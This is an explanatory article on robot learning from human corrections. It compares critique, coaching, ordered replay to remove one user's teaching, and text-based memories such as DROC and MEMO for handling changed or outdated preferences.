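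In a simulation where a robot had to place a mug in a coffee machine, OopsieRecover succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while imitation succeeded 28% of the time after eight or more. The researchers tested both in 25 scenes they hadn't used for corrections.

They also tested directly whether a rejected action could return. The robot received one correction for hitting the machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the arm towards the handle in ten new simulated scenes and let the system take over. It detected the danger and prevented the collision every time.

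This is the most direct test in these studies of whether a mistake recurs, since it recreated the specific mistake instead of waiting for it to happen. But ten successes would not be unusual even if the system failed one time in ten. The researchers also set every trial on course for a collision, so the test doesn't show how often the rule would interrupt a safe movement. And because the rules describe the positions of objects, they can't directly represent a complaint about force, such as "you're gripping it too hard".

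### Giving the robot a critique before its next attempt

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and tell it what it did wrong before it tries again. The RoboThink experiments showed that ordinary VLAs usually can't use such feedback without extra training, but a general AI model that controls a robot directly may be able to.

In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots by writing numerical commands. It also had to state the purpose of each action, such as "carry the held bottle toward the plant". The same model then acted as a critic and compared each action's result with its stated purpose.

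They tried the critique on one failed attempt to water a plant with a spray bottle. GPT-6 Astra made two new attempts from the same starting position. Both prompts included the fact that the earlier attempt had failed and the purposes the model had stated for three of its actions. One prompt also included the critic's comments on those actions, including that the nozzle had faced away from the plant.

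Without the critique, the robot repeated the rejected action, pulling the trigger while the bottle pointed away from the plant. With the critique, it turned the nozzle towards the plant and succeeded. A single pair of attempts is very weak evidence that the critique helped. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 11 attempts at tasks from the same benchmark without any critique, so the success could have been luck. The successful attempt was also much longer, at 12,536 control steps compared with 575 for the failed one.

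When the critic was given the purpose of an action, it agreed with people about the outcome 79% of the time, on 400 actions that both had judged. Without the purpose, agreement fell to 25%, mostly because the critic marked the outcome as uncertain.

But a critic that judges an action by its stated purpose can detect a failure of execution, not a wrong purpose. If the robot states that it will carry the mug to the upper shelf and does so, the critic counts the action as a success, even if the person wanted the lower shelf and still has to say "not there". The critique also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if the next prompt omits it, the robot is as likely to make the mistake as before.

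Advice during a task can also do harm. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to coach a simulated kitchen robot by naming the next step, such as turning on the stove. Telling a stuck robot the right next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task. But when the coach gave instructions throughout every attempt, overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%.

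Training on the coached attempts worked better than training on the robot's own uncoached successes. Tao and colleagues kept only the successful coached attempts, replaced the coach's instructions with the original request and trained the policy on them. The policy then succeeded 56.8% of the time without the coach, or 59.3% if the coach had received a written description of the scene instead of camera images. Training on the uncoached successes reached 51.9%.

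This method uses no negative labels, but if the coach says "take the mug to the lower shelf" before the robot turns, the training data includes the right choice at the moment when the robot would otherwise have gone wrong. The imitated takeovers at the upper shelf didn't provide this.

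## Taking back an earlier lesson

After a robot has learned to avoid the upper shelf, the person may decide that mugs belong there after all. Similarly, one of several people who taught a robot may move out, withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it badly. The robot then has to unlearn one lesson and keep the others, including those it learned afterwards.

In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), Pathak and Krishna studied what happens when an operator removes one of several users. They worked in simulation, where they could compute exactly what the robot would have learned without that person.

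### Three users with conflicting preferences

The robot began with a small neural network trained on 200 demonstrations. Three users, A, B and C, each a program with fixed preferences, then took turns correcting it.

In both tasks, the users disagreed about how the robot should move and where it should put an object. In the first task, the robot carried the object through one of two gaps in a wall and put it down in a goal area. User A wanted the low gap and a low drop position, B wanted the high gap and a high position, and C wanted the high gap, a middle position and a slow speed. In the second task, an arm with three joints placed an object on a shelf, and the users disagreed about the direction of the elbow, the place on the shelf and the speed.

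The policy's input doesn't include who is watching, so the policy can't learn to use the low gap for user A and the high gap for user B. Instead, each user's lessons partly overwrite the others'.

In each session, the robot made ten attempts while one user corrected it, and was then trained for 200 steps. Half of each training batch came from that session's corrections, a quarter from the replay buffer of earlier corrections and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

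To remove A's teaching, Pathak and Krishna aimed for the robot that would have resulted if A had never taught it. They produced it by rerunning the whole process without A's sessions. Training only on B's and C's recorded corrections gives a different result, because without A, B and C would have watched a robot that behaved differently and corrected it at different moments. An operator with real users can't do this rerun, because B and C would have to repeat weeks of teaching.

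The researchers measured how close each method came by comparing actions in the same $N$ = 1,000 states:

$$d(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \lVert \pi_1(s) - \pi_2(s) \rVert$$

Half of the states came from the target robot's own attempts and half from moments when the removed user, A, had corrected the robot. Because training is partly random, two runs without A also differ slightly, by an amount called the noise floor. A method that ends one noise floor from the target has done as well as can be expected. Before any removal, the robot was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the target, so the effects are small and the conclusions depend on averages over 10 or 20 runs.

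### Replaying the sessions in order

The obvious method is to delete A's corrections and train the original network on everything else, mixed together. In the first task, when users corrected the robot by taking over, this method left the robot 1.30 noise floors from the target.

Ordered replay worked much better. The operator restores a copy of the network saved just before A's first session, then repeats every later session except A's, in the original order and with the same random seeds. The result was 0.91 noise floors from the target in the first task and 0.90 in the second, which is as close as training noise allows.

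Ordinary retraining failed mainly because it mixed the sessions and so lost their order. When the robot trains on sessions in their original order, the later ones have more influence on the final policy, and mixing them removes that advantage. Retraining shifted the robot towards the preferences of whoever had taught first (user A when the order was A, B, C, and user C when it was reversed). Deleting one person's data this way can therefore change whose wishes the robot favours among the remaining users.

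Pathak and Krishna tested whether the error came from A's influence on the other users' corrections by having every user correct the original, untaught robot. Ordinary retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors from the target in the first task. In the arm task, its error fell by 26%, so most of the error there had other causes.

### Why nudges are harder to remove

Ordered replay succeeds with takeovers because the recorded action is entirely the user's own. When a user only nudges the robot, the recorded action is a blend:

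$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{user}}$$

Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would have done, $a_{\text{user}}$ is what the user wanted and α is the strength of the correction. At a strength of 0.3, the record is 70% the robot's own action.

Suppose A has taught the robot to lower the mug by 10 mm per step, and B wants it to rise by 10 mm. B's nudge produces 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4 mm, so the mug still goes down, and the log stores that movement as B's correction. If the robot would have kept the mug level without A's teaching, the same nudge would have produced 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = +3 mm. Deleting A's data leaves the −4 mm in B's records. If B had taken over instead of nudging, the record would be +10 mm with or without A's teaching.

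At a strength of 0.3, ordered replay ended 1.50 noise floors from the target in the first task and 1.69 in the second. In the first task, it missed the target at strengths from 0.2 to 0.6 but reached it at 0.1 and at strengths of 0.8 or more. The leftover habit was modest, since at strengths up to 0.45 the robot followed the removed user's preferences in at most about 6 more of every 100 test attempts than the target robot did.

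Relabelling is meant to repair the records by adding B's push (in the example, −4 − (−10) = +6 mm) to the action of the robot that the operator is rebuilding. If that robot keeps the mug level, the new label is +6 mm, twice the correct +3, because B was pushing against A's habit. In this example +6 is still closer to +3 than −4 is, but in the experiments relabelling did worse than plain replay at every strength.

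Relabelling hardly changed the distance from the target, even when it used B's true wishes, which no operator knows. A had also changed which situations the others saw, and the log doesn't contain the corrections they would have given in other situations.

Two other methods reduced the robot's success on the arm task. Training the network to fit the removed user's corrections less closely cut success from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a small add-on network and then deleting one of those networks cut it to 2%.

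### The habit that stayed in the replay buffer

An operator could also just stop listening to one user and let the others carry on. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a harmful user, H, who wanted the object just outside the goal area. The remaining users corrected that habit whenever it appeared, and it soon faded. H's preferred gap was more persistent. The table shows how much more often the robot used that gap than a robot that had never met H, in percentage points, when all the remaining users preferred the other gap:

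| Further rounds without H | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's old corrections kept in the buffer | 66 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| H's old corrections deleted | 66 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the old corrections in place, the habit shrank to 15% of its initial size and stayed there, even though every remaining user opposed it. Deleting those corrections and changing nothing else reduced it to 2%. The difference after eight rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it comes from only ten runs of one simulated task.

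Waiting doesn't solve this, because old corrections fade slowly. If three people have each taught four sessions of equal size, one person's corrections make up a third of the buffer and about 8% of each training batch. After 16 more sessions from the others, they still make up a seventh of the buffer and nearly 4% of each batch. The remaining users also step in only when the robot takes the wrong gap, so they probably correct the habit less often as it becomes rarer.

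The effect depended on which users remained. When at most half of them opposed H's gap, the habit faded completely, even with the old corrections in the buffer.

### What this suggests for one person who changes their mind

Pathak and Krishna removed whole users, and their simulated users never changed their minds, so applying the buffer result to a single person is an inference. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the conflicting corrections coming from two people. If someone spends a month moving mugs to the upper shelf and then starts moving them to the lower one, the old takeovers stay in the buffer and keep training the robot to use the upper shelf. A sole owner who has changed their mind also opposes the old habit every time, and H's habit persisted under that same condition.

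When a person replaces an earlier correction, the robot should delete the old one as well as add the new one. A change such as "no, wait, the shelf was right" is easier to handle if it comes before the next training session.

A change of mind is harder to handle than a departure in one respect, because the person usually wants to keep part of the old lesson, such as the steady carrying. Pathak and Krishna's log records who gave each correction, when they gave it, and what the robot would have done without it. It doesn't record what the correction was about, so the operator can't tell from the log which part to delete.

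Replaying the log also can't reliably show who taught the robot a habit. With six users, replaying the sessions without each user in turn gave a ranking that correlated only weakly with their true influence (0.25 for takeovers), no better than counting each person's corrections (0.24). With three users, one of them clearly harmful, replay identified the harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs. Because the log contains the removed person's data, the operator has to delete the log and every later copy of the network once the replay is done.

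### DROC and advice stored as text

A lesson is easier to remove if it never enters the network. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, presented DROC, which stores what people say as text and numbers. A language model, GPT-4, does most of the work:

1. It decides whether a correction concerns the plan ("you should open the drawer first") or a movement ("a little to the right"), and changes the plan or the robot's code accordingly.
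2. When the plan or movement is finished, it extracts what might be useful again, such as a preference, a limit of the robot or a grip position, and files it under the name of the task.
3. For a new task, it picks out past tasks with a similar meaning, then uses the one whose object looks most similar. A drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grip from one with a knob, even if the instructions are nearly identical.

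On a real robot arm, DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as a system that treated each correction as a new instruction, and few or none after two rounds. When a new task depended on a user preference from an earlier one, DROC needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that reused old plans without extracting the lesson. Three of the researchers gave the movement corrections, and a single person handled each task to keep the corrections consistent, so those tests didn't cover conflicting advice.

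### How MEMO retrieves and combines advice

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea with MEMO, which collects advice from many people in a "skillbook". A language model paraphrases each remark and files it under the action and the objects involved. When a step succeeds, MEMO also stores a template, which is a general version of the code that worked.

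Before each new step, MEMO scores the stored entries by similarity:

$$r = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(q_{\text{act}}, v_{\text{act}}) + \lambda_2 \cos(q_{\text{obj}}, v_{\text{obj}})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

The first cosine compares the planned action with the entry's action, the second compares the objects, and the λ values weight the two scores. If the robot is about to place a mug, advice about placing a glass might score 1 for the action and 0.6 for the object, while advice about washing a mug might score 0.2 and 1. With both weights at 0.5, the totals are 0.8 and 0.6, so the advice about placing a glass ranks first. The robot then writes new code using the highest-scoring entries as a guide.

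Between tasks, MEMO groups entries that share an action and object, and a language model condenses each group. The model also receives the templates for that kind of step and drops advice that contradicts them, on the assumption that advice should be consistent with code that worked.

Twenty people gave 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. On five new simulated tasks, MEMO then succeeded 78% of the time without further help, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Christie and colleagues also tested the skillbook on a real arm, where people could give up to five more corrections per attempt:

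| Method | Success in 25 attempts | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.5 |
| MEMO without grouping | 84% | 2.2 |
| DROC, given the same earlier feedback | 60% | 2.8 |

Grouping made little difference to success on the real arm, probably because people could correct the ungrouped version's mistakes, though they had to do so more often. It mattered more in simulation, where irrelevant advice sometimes misled the ungrouped version. That version succeeded at pouring from a can 40% of the time, compared with 100% for full MEMO.

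### When stored advice is out of date

MEMO's similarity score doesn't distinguish old advice from new. "Mugs go on the upper shelf" and "mugs go on the lower shelf" concern the same action and object, so they get the same score. If the robot already has a template that successfully put mugs on the upper shelf, the grouping step might even drop a new remark about the lower shelf because it conflicts with code that worked. Christie and colleagues didn't test a change of preference, so this is a risk in the design rather than an observed failure.

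Experiments with software agents suggest that the risk is serious. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reversed simulated users' preferences partway through a series of tasks. After the reversal, an agent that kept every memory chose correctly 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. In a separate test, in which the correct tool changed, a method that replaced an old memory only after a new success scored 21%, compared with 31% for no memory, because the old memory kept the agent from achieving the success needed to replace it.

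Zhou and colleagues give each memory a key, which identifies its topic, and a value. "Shelf for mugs" could be a key and "upper" its value. When enough new evidence contradicts the value, their system moves the memory to an archive that the agent doesn't consult. This raised performance after the preference reversal to 87.2%, only slightly better than with no memory, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. The method also relies on recognising that two remarks have the same key, which is harder for remarks like "be more careful in here".

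*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps a readable profile of each user, with each preference stored under a key. A new value replaces the old one, and a retraction deletes it. The system is told to store only lasting preferences, so it doesn't record "I don't want meat today" as a vegetarian diet. With a stored diet, the robot chose 24 of 24 sandwich-making steps correctly, and 20 of 24 after the user changed their diet. Separate profiles also let two people keep opposite preferences, which the single network in Pathak and Krishna's study couldn't do. In a packing task with two profiles in memory, the robot chose 16 of 18 steps correctly for the person asking.

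Advice can stop applying even if the person who gave it hasn't changed their mind. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that a new tool can invalidate what a robot has learned about force but not what it has learned about the order of assembly. Similarly, if someone replaces a shelf, the robot should forget the old shelf's height but remember which mugs go there.

### Editing a memory or retraining a network

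A readable memory is much easier to correct than a neural network, because the person can see what the robot has stored and change a line, which takes effect on the next task. In *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026), changing which colour of object the robot should pick up required only an edit to a program, with no new demonstrations. In a study with six people, *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing written lessons from one task cut the corrections needed on a similar task from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial.

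Researchers can also edit a trained network directly, but such edits may be incomplete. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to release a cup in the wrong place. Editing the network raised its success from 5 to 18 out of 20, while retraining without the bad demonstrations achieved 20 out of 20. However, a statistical test could identify the removed demonstrations perfectly after the edit. This matters when someone has withdrawn consent, though it may not when they have only changed their mind about where a cup goes.

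Written memory suits preferences that people can put into words, such as which shelf to use. How to carry something steadily is harder to write down, and in a robot that runs on a VLA, that skill is mostly in the network's weights. Deleting a remark may also not remove all of its effects. MEMO merges advice from several people into one entry and turns successful attempts into templates, so code written while the robot followed the old advice could keep sending mugs to the upper shelf after the remark is deleted.
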